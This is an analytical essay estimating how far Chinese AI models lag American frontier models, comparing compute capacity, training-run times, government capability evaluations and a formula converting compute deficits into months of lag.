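| Date | Capacity (H100e) | Days to complete the run |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 81,000 | 204 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 104,000 | 159 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 117 |

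These times are optimistic. Huawei has reported about 30% utilisation on a run with some 6,000 of its chips, and keeping a much larger cluster working together is harder. Even when a country has plenty of chips, a training run can therefore be limited by how many can work on it together. In July 2025 Epoch AI calculated that Huawei's Ascend chips in China could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year, enough for 20 runs the size of Grok 4. But dozens of developers shared those chips and used many of them to answer users.

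Weak chips are also harder to combine. Developers have to divide a model among more of them, so the chips spend more time waiting for data, which moves more slowly between chips than from a chip's own memory. In ChinaTalk's example, eight Nvidia B200s can together read 64 terabytes a second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 terabytes a second with each other.

Chinese developers have still made progress with large clusters. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without going back to an earlier saved version. Cunningham estimates that training took 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the model's 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens. He thinks the chips were probably similar to Huawei's 910B, in which case the cluster amounted to about 19,000 H100e and the final run took about 33 days. Nobody has independently verified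 Meituan's account. Even if it is accurate, the cluster was only about a tenth of the size needed for the Grok 4 run.

But a rival may not need such a large run. Kimi K3, announced by the Beijing company Moonshot in July 2026, has 104 billion active parameters. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used to train the model. If it used 35 trillion, as LongCat did, the formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cunningham estimates about 2.4 × 10²⁵, a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Finishing a run of that size in 90 days would take about 9,000 H100e at 35% utilisation, or 27,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips under his more cautious assumptions. The requirement is therefore 185,000 H100e or 9,000, depending on which model the analyst assumes the rival wants to match.

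### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators can measure a lag by finding an older American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one and counting the months between their releases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It chose an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task that together best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

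CAISI repeated the exercise for a model from another Chinese company in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both models on cyberattack skills.

| Chinese model | Tests | American model at a similar level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
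| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, 70 narrow cyber tests | between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 5–8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, 70 narrow cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

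The choice of tests affects the estimated lag far more than statistical error does. CAISI's margin for V4 Pro is 28 points either way. If American models gained 460 points in eight months, that margin equals about half a month of progress, while replacing DeepSeek's tests with CAISI's adds six months to the lag.

Some tests can no longer separate the best models. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three sets of mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can choose tests on which their models do well, and models may have seen the answers to public tests during training. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and nobody outside CAISI could have trained a model on PortBench.

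The fall in China's estimated lag from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2 is weak evidence that China is catching up. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, no better than V4 Pro. The second assessment also left out ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points.

Kimi K3 shows the same contrast. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests whose results Moonshot published, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest American models in cyber tasks. K3 completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.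 A model can be close to the frontier in some skills and well behind in others, so a single estimate of its lag in months is only an average.

CAISI also compared only publicly released models. If American companies have stronger unreleased models, China's lag behind the best existing model is longer.

### Why the lag can be short when the compute deficit is large

The lag in computing is much longer than these lags in capability. Understanding AI cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry. The Horinger site has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months. On that trend, Horinger is about 27 months behind Colossus 2.

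Part of the explanation is that the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that it falls fourfold each year, or as much as tenfold according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 11 times as many chip-hours, on better chips, and performed no better. This one comparison can't establish an annual rate, because Meta chose a design that uses all its parameters for every token.

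An analyst can convert a compute deficit into a lag. Suppose the leader uses D times as much training compute as the rival. The leader's older models used less compute than its present ones, and with better methods the rival can now match them using less still. If the leader's training compute grows by a factor c each year, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g, then:

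**lag in years = ln D ÷ ln(c × g)**

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. That covers more than training, but it gives a rough value of 3 for c:

| Leader's advantage in training compute | Lag if g = 4 | Lag if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 8 months |
| 20 times | 14 months | 11 months |

A tenfold deficit is therefore compatible with the eight-month lag CAISI measured for V4 Pro, if efficiency improves quickly. The six-month lag for GLM-5.2 would imply a deficit of only about 3.5 to 5.5 times. If Z.ai's real deficit is larger, it must have some other advantage, or the tests overstate its model's capability. The formula also assumes that the rival's methods are as efficient as the leader's.

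One such advantage is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It lets a follower pay only to copy a skill that the leader paid to develop. Patel and colleagues think some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. They also describe how DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach reasoning to smaller models that lacked it. But a follower can copy only the skills that appear in the stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws. Distillation could have this effect if American models refuse to demonstrate such attacks. But GLM-5.2 was closer to the American frontier in cyber tasks than it was overall, so the explanation doesn't fit every Chinese model.

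Published methods help too. DeepSeek described how V3 stores the context of a conversation in much less memory and does part of its training with 8-bit numbers. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that 8-bit training somewhat less than doubles effective compute. American developers can also use these methods, and Patel and colleagues expected them to do so almost immediately. Publication therefore shortens China's lag only if Chinese developers learn more from others than others learn from them.

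Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. In July 2026 DeepSeek released a new version of V4-Flash with the same size and design as the April preview. Cunningham reports DeepSeek's claim that the new version substantially outperformed the larger V4-Pro preview on several coding and agent tests. An analyst who estimated compute only from parameters and training tokens would have expected no change.

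### Extending the lag or working from compute

An analyst can project the lag forward by assuming that Chinese models will stay about four to eight months behind American ones. The best Chinese model of July 2027 would then match American models released between November 2026 and March 2027. Like a projection from a factory's output, this forecast requires no theory of what the rival wants, and it already reflects smuggled chips and efficient methods that nobody has counted.

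An estimate of a rival's capability based on its lag behind American developers will fail if the conditions behind the lag change. American companies could restrict access to their best models, which would leave rivals with fewer answers to copy. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the lag to grow as developers learned to put more compute into reasoning. R1 had appeared only about four months after OpenAI announced o1, which it nearly matched. The longer lags in CAISI's overall results fit that prediction, but the tests are too different to confirm it. Large imports of Nvidia chips, or a pause by American developers, could shorten the lag.

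The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. In the spring of 2026, a lag of eight months equaled about 460 points on CAISI's scale. If American progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the gap would grow to about 920 points.

An analyst estimating V3's capability from its training compute would have wrongly placed it far below Llama 3.1-405B, because V3 needed so few chip-hours. The method fails when better training gets more capability from each operation, or when the analyst has to guess the number of training tokens, as with K3. It can also fail because the analyst studies the wrong company. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025, but DeepSeek V4 Pro had replaced it by April 2026.

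Compute is more useful for setting an upper limit on what a developer can train. A company with 20,000 H100e would need more than two years for a run the size of Grok 4, so an analyst can rule out the company finishing one within six months. Compute also gives some warning of changes before they affect the lag. If a Chinese developer connected 185,000 H100e at one site, it could attempt a run about 20 times as large as K3's before any new model appeared in the test results.

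Results on unpublished tests would help an analyst decide which forecast to trust. If a new Chinese model trained with roughly as much compute as K3 came within four months of the American frontier on PortBench, the case for predicting capability from compute would be much weaker. If Chinese models instead fell more than a year behind on such tests, while their developers kept reporting lags of two or three months on public ones, a shortage of compute would be a likely cause. An analyst would then have good reason to stop assuming that the old lag will continue.
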